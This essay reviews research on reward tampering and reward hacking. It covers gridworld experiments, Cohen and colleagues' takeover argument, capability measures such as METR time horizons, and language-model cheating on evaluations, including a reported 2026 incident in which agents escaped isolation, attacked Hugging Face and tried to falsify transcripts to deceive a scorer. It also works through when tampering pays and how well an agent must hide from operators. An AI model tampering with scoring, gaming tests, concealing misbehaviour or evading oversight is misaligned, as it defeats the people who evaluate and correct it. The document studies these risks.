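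The experiments didn't meet the first condition anyway. On an 8 × 8 board with a starting length of 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, k must exceed 55, but the largest value tested was 6. Behzadan and colleagues found that agents trained with rewarding drugs scored lower than agents in a game where the drug did nothing. The agents trained with rewarding drugs could have avoided them and played almost the same game as the others, so their lower scores suggest that they got stuck on a poor policy. But they ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and that difference was not statistically significant.

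The drug was also an item in the game, so eating it didn't interfere with the reward process. The model of human addiction that inspired the study is closer to interference. In that model, a drug produces a "better than expected" signal that learning can never cancel, so the estimated value of taking the drug keeps rising. The drug in Snake gives an ordinary reward, which Q-learning can learn to predict.

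*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small environment in which a learner can go wrong by overestimating how well it will act later. The agent earns 50 for reaching some gold and loses 1 per step. On the way it can drink whisky for an extra 5, after which it acts at random most of the time. The drink is worthwhile only if it delays the gold by fewer than five steps. Q-learning values each situation as if the agent will act optimally from then on, so its estimate for drinking assumes the agent will still walk straight to the gold. Sarsa, a related algorithm, values situations by what the agent actually does next, so it can learn that drinking is a mistake.

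### Language models in text gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these grids into text and used reinforcement learning to train language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the grids. They report that the models locked into locally rewarding strategies before finding better ones. Only one of the four grids clearly shows a strategy that also did badly on the reward the models were trained on.

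In that environment, Island Navigation, the agent must walk to a goal without touching water. Reaching the goal or falling into the water ends the episode, and each step costs 1. The smaller models learned to head for the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Their training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same episode and reinforces the better ones. An attempt that wanders for 50 steps scores −50, while one that drowns after five scores about −5. If no attempt in the group reaches the goal, drowning early scores best and is reinforced. One run of the largest model escaped this pattern and scored about 45, close to the maximum.

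Several remedies failed. Çağatan and Zhao tried crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes, which made no difference on the two grids where they tested it. On one of those grids, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the outcome, and a longer record of past moves did not help. A small bonus for varied output had no effect, and a larger one made the models incoherent.

Two of the other environments pose a different problem, though they look similar. In Boat Race, the agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and it can do this without completing a lap by stepping back and forth on one tile. The trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models did this and scored about 22. Leike and colleagues designed the loop to earn as much as racing, and a larger model that completed laps without any training on the game scored only 24, so more exploration would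 give a learner almost no reason to change.

In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut loses an agent 30 points if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of all episodes. A hidden score deducts the 30 points whether or not a supervisor is present. Two of three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with a visible score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, although the budget ran out before training had converged. Taking the shortcut in every unsupervised episode would produce this 15-point gap between the scores, so both models apparently did that. The smaller model's lower visible score suggests that it also took the shortcut when supervised. The larger model had apparently learned to take it only when unsupervised, which is close to the best policy for the visible reward.

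The agent can't tamper with its reward in any of these four grids. In a fifth, Tomato Watering, it can do so by putting a bucket over its head that makes every tomato plant look watered. Çağatan and Zhao tested four language models on this grid without training them on it. GPT-5-mini had the highest visible score, about 13, and a hidden score of 3.4, which is consistent with some use of the bucket. They estimate that the best possible visible score is about 55, so this model tampered much less than a reward maximizer would.

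### Short-sighted tampering and planned seizure

Metoyer's agents had a tampering action that was always available and worked immediately. Nobody tried to take it away, and in most runs it carried no penalty. Cohen and colleagues instead predict that an agent would deliberately seize control of its reward signal and then defend that control. They wrote in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that deploying such an agent would likely be incompatible with humanity's survival. An agent that presses reset at random for 600 steps is not evidence for the deliberate takeover they predict.

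The two kinds of tampering should respond differently to changes in the environment. If tampering required twenty unrewarded steps of preparation, a learner that repeats whatever was recently rewarded would rarely complete them, but a far-sighted planner would if the gain were large enough. A small penalty also has less effect on a planner. If control of the signal adds 0.3 reward per step for a thousand steps, the planner should accept any one-time penalty below 300. If operators removed the tampering option whenever they noticed its use, a planner would have a reason to hide the tampering or to stop the operators, while a short-sighted learner would lose the option and return to its other habits. Evasion alone doesn't show which kind of agent is tampering, because the REALab agent learned to evade its detector by trial and error.

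Short-sighted tampering is usually easier to notice because the agent does its task badly from the start. It can still do damage if getting the near-term reward involves an irreversible action, such as deleting the records used to compute the reward.

### Whether better agents make these mistakes less often

Cohen also allows that an agent with no incentive to seek power might seek it anyway, because its method of finding a policy is never exact and can produce a bad one. He expects such failures to become rarer as agents advance, but thinks it would be hard to be more than about 97 percent confident that they won't lead to catastrophe.

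The arithmetic supports him when tampering lowers the agent's own return. In Metoyer's DoorKey task with the reset action, failing to solve a layout lowers the return by at least 0.71 compared with the best plan, so an agent whose return is within 0.07 of the best must solve the layouts at least 90 percent of the time. The experiments also offer some support. In Island Navigation, where the smaller models learned to drown, four stronger language models all scored close to the maximum without any training on the task.

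But a high average score doesn't guarantee a small shortfall in every environment. More training didn't correct Metoyer's DoorKey agents within 2 million steps, and scale helped only one run of the 14-billion-parameter model on Island Navigation. A more capable agent can also do more harm with each mistake, so failing less often doesn't guarantee less damage overall.

Cohen's expectation also covers only tampering that is a mistake by the agent's own standard. When tampering serves the agent's objective, the shortfall bound instead implies that a better optimizer must tamper more. The Absent Supervisor results fit this pattern on a small scale. The larger model apparently stopped taking the shortcut when it would be punished, but not when the supervisor was absent.

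## How capable an agent must be before the argument applies

A better optimizer should tamper more when tampering serves its objective, but only if it can. Cohen and colleagues write about "sufficiently advanced" agents, a phrase that covers several abilities, and an agent may have some of them long before the others.

### Four abilities

To take control of its reward and keep it, an agent has to do four things:

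- Represent where its reward comes from, so that "the number comes from the camera" is among the possibilities it considers.
- Find an intervention, meaning a sequence of actions that would change the number.
- Carry out the intervention without a mistake that ruins it.
- Keep the intervention in place when people try to correct it.

Each of these is harder in some surroundings than in others. Suppose an agent writes programs and earns a reward for each test its code passes. If protection is weak, the tests are in a folder the agent can edit, and nobody looks at them afterwards. Under strong protection, the tests run on a separate computer, and engineers audit the scores every day and shut the agent down if they find tampering.

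| Ability | Weakly protected reward | Strongly protected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the source of reward | Read the test file | Infer that an unseen computer runs the tests and records a score |
| Find an intervention | Notice that the file is editable | Discover a flaw in the other computer's software, or a way to deceive an engineer |
| Carry it out | Run one command | Complete many steps, any of which could raise an alarm |
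| Keep it in place | Do nothing, because nobody checks | Get past every audit, or stop the engineers from acting |

An agent that can barely program might manage everything in the middle column, but even a team of skilled people might fail at what is in the right-hand column. The AIXIjs agents needed even less skill, because they only had to find a route across a few squares to the blue tile.

Cohen said in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy that the intelligence an agent needs to escape human control "depends on what world they're in". He says people might make escape harder, or they might "sleepwalk" into a world where agents barely more intelligent than people could escape.

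Cohen doubts that two common protections would raise the threshold much. One is having a person approve every action. He argues that an agent attempting a takeover would have to avoid suspicious-looking actions anyway, so the approval adds little difficulty. This argument is less convincing for the agent with the editable test file, which would otherwise have no need to hide anything. The other is having weaker AI agents supervise stronger ones. If all the agents are reinforcement learners, one that gained control could set every supervisor's reward to the maximum, and the supervisors would have no reason to object.

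How well an agent must hide its tampering depends on what happens when people discover it. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per step and tampering earns 1, but at each step the operators have a small chance λ of discovering the tampering and shutting the agent down for good. With N steps left and no discounting, tampering earns an average of

$$\frac{1-(1-\lambda)^N}{\lambda}$$

and honest work earns 0.9N. For a long run, tampering is better only if the agent has more than about an 81 percent chance of lasting to the end undiscovered. With 1,000 steps left, λ must be below about 1 in 4,700, and with 10,000 steps left, below about 1 in 47,000. An agent with a longer future therefore has to hide better. But if the operators only undo the tampering and put the agent back to work, the agent loses nothing when they catch it. Tampering then pays even if they will catch it at the next step.

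### Cohen's threshold

Cohen uses "sufficiently advanced" to mean capable enough to take over the world if the agent wanted to. He sets the threshold this high because people would try to shut the agent off once they noticed something wrong, with conventional weapons if necessary. The agent would have to control strategically important infrastructure to survive that. Cohen neither claims nor expects that merely human-level AI would threaten human existence, except by helping people create more advanced AI. He also makes no claim about "merely Einstein-level agents".

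This is the threshold for catastrophe, and an agent far below it can edit its own test file. Representing the source of reward probably also requires less capability. In the University of Oxford summary, Cohen reasons that a very advanced agent can be expected to notice any possible explanation of its rewards that people can think of. That puts the requirement at roughly human level, or lower if the agent reads a file that contains the explanation.

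Cohen has also estimated how likely each of the six assumptions is to fail for at least a certain share of extremely advanced agents. He considers only agents whose developers are not trying to avoid the assumptions, and he supposes that at least ten groups run such agents.

| Assumption | Share of agents for which it fails | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level hypotheses | At least 5% | 10% |
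| 2. Rational weighing of learning | At least 40% / 80% / 90% | 40% / 10% / 5% |
| 3. No strong bias against μprox | At least 35% / 75% / 90% | 25% / 10% / 3% |
| 4. Cheap experiments | At least 30% / 70% / 90% | 30% / 10% / 3% |
| 5. An intervening policy exists | At least 10% | 15% |
| 6. Beating weaker opponents | At least 1% | 5% |

For example, Cohen thinks there is a 40 percent chance that at least 40 percent of these agents do not weigh the value of learning rationally, but only a 5 percent chance that at least 90 percent do not.

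Cohen's credences are deliberately optimistic, and he warns readers not to take them as his real beliefs. He chose numbers high enough that he would be willing to defend them against someone who wanted them higher. Readers can't use them to rank the assumptions either, because he may have been more generous with some than with others.

Multiplying the credences also doesn't give the chance of survival, because a single agent that satisfies all six assumptions could be enough for a catastrophe. Cohen therefore separately estimates the chance that every dangerously advanced agent violates at least one assumption. His optimistic figure is 10 percent. He adds it to the chances that laws, a powerful group or the developers' own caution prevent the danger, and gets at most a 61 percent chance of survival if someone deploys artificial general intelligence by 2070. Most of that 61 percent comes from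 the chance that people stop such agents, rather than the chance that the assumptions fail.

Several of Cohen's reasons concern the limits of bounded agents. A myopic agent may have to give up significant reward to experiment, and experiments are useless to an agent that has stopped learning because it can't update its beliefs from the results. Cohen expects few developers to give up continued learning without a good reason. An agent may also fail to weigh the value of learning rationally if its training keeps it close to a policy that imitates people. Developers already use this method for reasons unrelated to preventing catastrophe, but Cohen expects it to become much less useful once reinforcement learning is generally superhuman.

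The chess program's bias against the proximal hypothesis depends on developers turning real problems into small artificial worlds. Cohen thinks a very advanced agent could do this better than developers can, so they would have little reason to confine it to such a world.

He considers only agents that are already extremely advanced, so his low credences for assumptions 1 and 6 are little guide to weaker agents. He describes assumption 6 as effectively the claim that "dangerous AI" is a coherent concept. An ordinary agent may fail to think of the proximal hypothesis or lose a contest with its operators, and neither failure would be evidence against his estimates.

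### Gradual improvement and sudden change

An agent's behavior can change suddenly even if its abilities improve gradually. Suppose an intervention takes 100 steps and a mistake at any step makes it fail. Honest work earns a reward of 0.9 per step, preparation doesn't reduce that reward, and failure means permanent shutdown. By the condition derived earlier, the agent should attempt the intervention only if its chance of success is above 90 percent.

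| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Worth attempting? |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | No |
| 99% | 37% | No |
| 99.8% | 82% | No |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | Yes |

If the agent judges its chances correctly, it makes no attempts until its reliability reaches about 99.89 percent, then attempts the intervention at every opportunity. Operators who count attempts would get no warning. A weaker agent that overestimates its chances would try too early and usually fail, and those failures could warn operators.

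In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early study of reward gaming, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed scoring rules in the Atari game Riverraid and in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood glucose control. For each rule, they compared the reward the agent was trained on with the reward its designers intended. As agents became more capable, the intended reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them.

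In one traffic simulation, the flawed rule rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Agents with small networks learned to merge cars onto a highway by slightly slowing the traffic already there. Agents with larger networks stopped the merging cars. This raised the average speed because most cars were on the highway and could move faster, but the cars on the ramp never got through and the average commute became longer.

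Pan and colleagues varied network size by two to four orders of magnitude. They also tested three other kinds of capability, each in one simulation. Longer training in Riverraid at first improved the intended reward and then reduced it. Finer control of a car's acceleration reduced the intended reward while the reward from the flawed rule stayed about the same. More infection testing, which gave the epidemic agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect. In the last two cases, the agents gained little reward from the flawed rule, so a stronger incentive to exploit it can't fully explain why they did worse at the intended task.

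Greater capability did not always do harm. In Riverraid, one flawed rule rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better under this rule and also scored more points in the ordinary game, because both the flawed rule and the intended one happened to reward flying well.

All nine cases concern flawed scoring rules, and none required an agent to take control of the reward process or resist correction. They are evidence that larger agents can find exploits that smaller ones miss, and that the change with size is sometimes abrupt. Scale can also reduce some failures, as it apparently did for Çağatan and Zhao's larger language model when a supervisor was present, but their few training runs are weak evidence of a general trend.

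An agent can also become more capable without further training if its operators let it compute for longer. Osogami (2025) points out in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that when several people run the same randomized search, at least one run is more likely to exploit a loophole. Suppose one search in 1,000 finds a way to tamper. The chance that at least one search finds it is then 63 percent across 1,000 independent searches and above 99 percent across 5,000. Tests of a single short run could miss an intervention that the same model is likely to find in wide use.

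### Identifying dangerous planners before testing them

"Regulating advanced artificial agents", a 2024 article in *Science* by Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, proposes that governments regulate some agents before anyone can test them. It concerns long-term planning agents (LTPAs), which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer the ones they expect to serve a goal better over a long time. Reinforcement learners with long horizons are the main example. A 2024 summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research center where Cohen was a fellow, quotes the central rule: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". The article also proposes strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

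The case for acting before testing is that testers can learn whether an agent would escape human control only by giving it a real opportunity, which is dangerous, or a fake one. An agent that recognizes the fake has a reason to behave well until people deploy it. Cohen tells the Center for AI Policy that such tricks could work on the most advanced agents for years, producing hundreds of papers, and then fail on the first agent that recognizes them.

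Regulators would therefore judge a planner by what went into building it. As Cohen describes the method in the interview, it has three steps:

1. Experts list the capabilities that would let an agent escape human control and take over infrastructure.
2. They estimate the resources and training methods that could produce an agent with those capabilities.
3. Regulators prohibit long-term planners built with enough resources that nobody can rule out the capabilities, even if the agent has never shown them.

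Cohen would exempt systems trained with too little computation to be a threat, as well as pure imitators of human behavior. To predict human text well, an imitator might need more cognitive capacity than the people it imitates, but he expects its output to be no more competent than theirs. He grants that further training might redirect the extra capacity towards another goal. An imitator could therefore represent a reward process in great detail without searching for ways to control it, but later reinforcement learning might train it to search for them.

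Cohen accepts the objection that the rule would prohibit some harmless systems. He says that some long-term planners would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to tell which ones. Better research could narrow the prohibited category, though he doesn't expect a very precise boundary.

Osogami agrees that the most dangerous planners should not be built, but objects to how the proposal would identify them. The proposal doesn't specify what amount of resources would be sufficient, and its only specific criterion is training computation. In the interview, Cohen gives only a rough range for the number of operations, with an exponent in the twenties or perhaps the thirties. A limit on training would also miss an agent that becomes dangerous through extensive search after training. Limiting that search is also difficult, because an agent can store the results of one run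 and use them in another.

Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. Developers could raise the limit by one action once experience shows that all shorter sequences carry very low risk. This would help with the strongly protected reward, where tampering takes many steps, but it would not stop an agent from editing an open test file with a single command unless developers had already recognized that command as harmful and removed it.

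Another objection is to the claim that testing will fail. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) accepts that more capable systems may get better at telling tests from real use, but calls the evidence that testing will eventually stop working "far from conclusive". Cohen's dilemma shows how a test could mislead people, but not how capable an agent must be to recognize the test, or whether testers can improve as fast as agents do.

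### Task length as a measure of capability

The best-known measure of how capable current systems are is the 50 percent time horizon published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes people, that a model completes half the time. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, and the update added much longer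 and more open-ended tasks.

Whether an agent can find and carry out an intervention depends partly on how long the task takes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) predicts that any plan to take control of humanity would be complex and require a long time horizon. Editing an open test file takes a programmer about a minute, so current models are far more capable than they need to be to intervene in a weakly protected reward. Breaking into a separate, audited computer might take skilled people weeks.

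A time horizon doesn't distinguish the ability to find a plan from the ability to carry it out. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that language-model agents did worse when they acted step by step than when they planned everything in advance, even though they could have planned first in both cases. Most failures came from trying actions that were impossible in the current situation, which the agents could have checked. The benchmark treated every such mistake as fatal, and models trained for long reasoning may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that an agent could know how to tamper with a well-protected reward but fail when it tried.

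A success rate of 50 percent is also too low for many interventions. The agent in the 100-step example needs more than 90 percent, so the longest intervention worth attempting is shorter than its 50 percent horizon.

The horizons are uncertain. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a measured horizon is ten hours, the true horizon could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to about five months of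 progress.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not be equal steps in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes counting doublings of the horizon a poor way to predict when a model will be able to carry out a given intervention.

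Benchmark tasks may also overstate the models' abilities. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work, which is messier than a benchmark. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

Newsroom America reports a related weakness in METR's November results. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has improved models' coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is unclear or takes a long time to confirm.

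An agent that can see its reward can tell immediately and clearly whether it has changed the number, much as it can run a test to check its code. But to deceive auditors for months, it has to guess what they will notice, and it may get no feedback until they shut it down. Progress on checkable tasks may therefore be a better guide to whether an agent can seize control of its reward signal than to whether it can keep that control.

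METR gives each model a task and measures whether it succeeds, so these measurements don't show whether a model would choose to tamper. Models have interfered with their own scoring in some evaluations, but a model that can do this won't usually do it just because it can. For example, Denison and colleagues' model could edit the code that computed its reward, but almost never did.

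## Evidence from language-model agents

After training, a language model usually receives no reward, and its parameters no longer change. If it then rewrites a test or looks for a flaw in the program that grades it, its target is a score, which may matter only to the people running the evaluation. Cohen and colleagues' argument concerns an agent that maximizes future reward, so it covers a deployed model only if the model pursues scores as such an agent would pursue reward.

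The same act can also have several causes. A model might overwrite a failing test to get a passing score, because overwriting tests often paid off in training, or because it took "make the tests pass" literally. Four questions help to sort the cases:

- Did the model act on the scoring process itself, or did it only obtain an answer or exploit a badly written task?
- Did it do so for the score?
- Did it plan this, or did it repeat a move that had paid before?
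- Did it try to keep control afterwards, for instance by stopping people from undoing the change?

The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe would do all four.

### A model that grades its own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let language models set their own reward during training, so in this case the reward was real. They first work out when controlling the reward is better for an agent than doing the task. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on what it observes. A task-focused action can change the observation only by changing the state of the world, while a manipulating action $a_w$ changes the observation directly. They assume that:

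- $a_w$ yields an expected reward of 1 in every state,
- no task-focused action yields an expected reward above some limit $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1, and
- $a_w$ is always available.

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest discounted return the agent can get after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Repeating $a_w$ forever earns $1/(1-\gamma)$, which no policy can exceed. A task-focused action earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most 1 at every later step, so

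$$Q^*(s,a_w)-Q^*(s,a)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\Big(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

If honest work earns at most 0.8 per step, the agent gives up at least 0.2 in reward on each honest step. This is the earlier seizure model without preparation, risk of failure or anyone reacting, so it doesn't apply to a reward that takes effort to reach.

The experiment trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a simple policy-gradient method. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarized news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In the first condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward, and the models did not grade their own answers. In the second, the models also graded their answers, but the grades had no effect on the reward. In the third, the models' grades were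 used as the reward.

Grade inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37. Part of the 0.55 may come from the measure of accuracy, ROUGE, which counts the wording a summary shares with a reference text. A good summary in different words scores low, so a high grade for it isn't necessarily a mistake. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward and close to zero or negative when it wasn't.

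Llama earned a reward of about 0.95 for summaries that scored about 0.05 on the outside measure, while the version trained on that measure scored about 0.20. The lower quality is unsurprising, since a better summary earned nothing extra when the grade was the reward. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75 percent of its arithmetic right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. But correct arithmetic earned no reward in this condition, so a simpler explanation is that training left an existing skill mostly intact.

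These models acted on the scoring process, and the comparison between conditions shows that reward caused much of the grade inflation. It doesn't show that either model understood its grade to be its reward, because a policy-gradient update makes high grades more likely whether or not the model understands this. The manipulation took one move and no planning, and the models had no opportunity to defend it. Africa and Ting conclude that separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive at this scale. They add that a model more aware of its situation might still inflate its grades, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

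### Cheating on tests of capability

Most of the other evidence comes from attempts to measure what models can do. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, summarizes cases from METR in which models exploited visible tests, used cached answers or manipulated the timer that measured their performance. Only the timer is clearly part of the scoring process. A model that copies a cached answer submits something it didn't work out, but the scorer still works as designed.

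*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* adapted one of METR's tasks, along with scenarios about chess and a model's own shutdown, and got results consistent with METR's. OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often after being told not to. Another language model, using a single prompt, judged what counted as a hack.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the estimate depended mainly on how it counted cheating. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

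| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in every run METR had for several of the informative long tasks, so discarding the cheating attempts left no data for those tasks. A measurement of capability can therefore fail on the tasks closest to the limits of a model's ability.

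METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task prohibits. In one of its examples, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both exposed information that the evaluation was meant to keep secret, but the model still had to submit something that passed. By the definitions used here, they are closer to gaming than to reward intervention. The first example did take some planning, since the code the model hid could help only with a later submission.

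METR also reports that the model concealed misbehavior. In incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model even tried to get another instance to hide evidence. These incidents are relevant to whether models protect what they have gained, though METR doesn't connect them with scores. METR is somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI's monitoring to catch it. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behavior, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

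### How often models interfere with scoring

*EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling reward-hacking rates from different tests. A rate means little unless the evaluators report what counts as a hack, how many runs they made, whether the model could access the tests or the scoring code, and whether the behavior persists after they close the loophole.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks published in November, meets several of these requirements. Across 14 models, 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3 percent) contained an attempt to exploit the evaluation. The count includes altering the evaluation machinery, recovering hidden answers and using gaps between a task and its checks. One model, Inkling, interfered with the scoring process by editing the program that collected its changes so that the program would omit changes to files Inkling wasn't allowed to touch. Another model, Argon, gamed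 the public tests by writing special shortcuts for the functions in them, but the shortcuts failed the hidden checks.

Argon had the highest rate, 5.3 percent, although its performance ranked in the middle. If the models had equal numbers of trials, that is 11 attempts in 208 trials. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the final check used its own clean copies of the source and the checking code. Across all types of exploit, eight received some credit before the evaluators set their scores to zero. The low rate may partly reflect this protection, but the attempts show that models sometimes try things that wouldn't work.

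*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) left a folder with the solution and the tests where models could read it. It ran 89 tasks with prompts at several levels, and at the highest level the prompt told the model not to read the folder's contents. GPT-5.6 Sol gave these results:

| Prompt | Runs with a hack | Completed runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 14 | 88 | 15.9% |
| Level 1 | 5 | 87 | 5.7% |
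| Level 2 | 0 | 89 | 0% |
| Level 3 (told not to read the folder) | 0 | 88 | 0% |

No hacks occurred in 88 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Other models looked for loopholes in the prohibition. GLM-5.2 had already run the solution and test scripts, and reasoned that the instruction prohibited only reading them. Gemini 3.1 Pro copied an input file that belonged to the grader. The benchmark's two kinds of hack are reading the tests and reading the solution. Neither changes the scorer, so the hack rates do not measure reward intervention.

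Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, looked for attempts to cheat in a setting where cheating could not succeed. Each model tried three times to make each of 20 difficult repairs to large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The models had no internet access and could read files but not change them. Gui had removed every later version of the code, so there was no finished repair to find.

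Nearly every model searched for one anyway. The models usually tried to solve the problem honestly first. When that stalled, they searched the project's history for a later version, and some also searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy or the hidden tests. They rarely searched on the easier problems. The models couldn't change any files, so the experiment could show whether they would search for answers but not whether they would alter the scorer. Gui's most serious category also includes some ordinary commands, such as listing installed software, which an engineer might use for an innocent reason.

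An agent that wants only a high score would also use tricks mainly on hard tasks. In the seizure model, an attempt that risks everything is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds the reward from honest work. A trick that works half the time isn't worth the risk for a model that expects to solve 90 percent of tasks like the present one, but it is a large improvement for a model that expects to solve 5 percent. A habit could produce this pattern too, since during training a trick raises the reward most on tasks where honest attempts fail.

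### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, when agents escaped the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

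METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers July 7 to 13. For the investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and submit secret data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with such tasks began looking for other ways to pass, and some found they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

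Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes that within four hours the agents had a general method of cheating on the tasks, which let them produce the secret data without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the data. OpenAI had not set up this check, so submitting the data would have been enough. Instead, the agents spent days trying to learn how the imagined scorer worked and how to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues.

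The agents acted on the scoring process, or at least tried to. They worked on replacing the programs they were supposed to attack, falsifying their own transcripts and tampering with the grading. They falsified actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all in small tests. METR saw no sign that they had found a general way past the scorer by July 13.

To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had AI systems label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during its busiest hour. The labels could include more than one reason per agent.

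| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and note that the two main reasons were often hard to tell apart. METR also based its overall judgment that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" on the messages and the agents' actions.

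This resembles a step in Cohen and colleagues' argument that the AIXIjs experiments left out. The agents were uncertain what determined their score, formed hypotheses about it, and ran experiments to find out. One agent explicitly weighed the benefit of a planned experiment against the risk. It estimated that the experiment could help only if its existing answer failed, which it considered less than 5 percent likely, while the risk to its own submission was more than 10 percent and perhaps more than 20. It cancelled the experiment shortly before submitting.

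Their reasoning was still far from ideal. Hundreds of agents acted on a false belief about the scorer, and many had no clear account of how an attack on Hugging Face would help them. But the agents planned extensively. One divided the work among hundreds of others and pursued several approaches at once, and agents near the end of their runs passed their notes to successors. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

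Some agents helped the others by volunteering for experiments that might ruin their own runs, sometimes under pressure from agents that wanted the results. An agent that cares only about its own score should not do this. In her personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, METR investigator Cotra (2026) lists this behavior among the findings she had not expected. Many of the volunteers believed that their runs were already disqualified, so they had little to lose, but at least one had a large budget left and still agreed to end its run early for the group.

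The evidence on keeping control is mixed. The agents never gained control of the scorer, so they had no such control to defend. Most of their concealment was aimed at automated checks, and METR found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people. When Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, some of the remaining agents decided to wait, and another considered telling the board that a credential no longer worked. But a large share of the agents had already stopped by then, apparently because something external had ended their runs. Others obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems that day, and OpenAI says the compromise of its infrastructure continued after the period METR studied.

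The task's structure may also explain why no agent built a lasting defence. Each agent submitted once and its run normally ended there, so even an agent that cared only about its score had no reason to protect the scorer afterwards.

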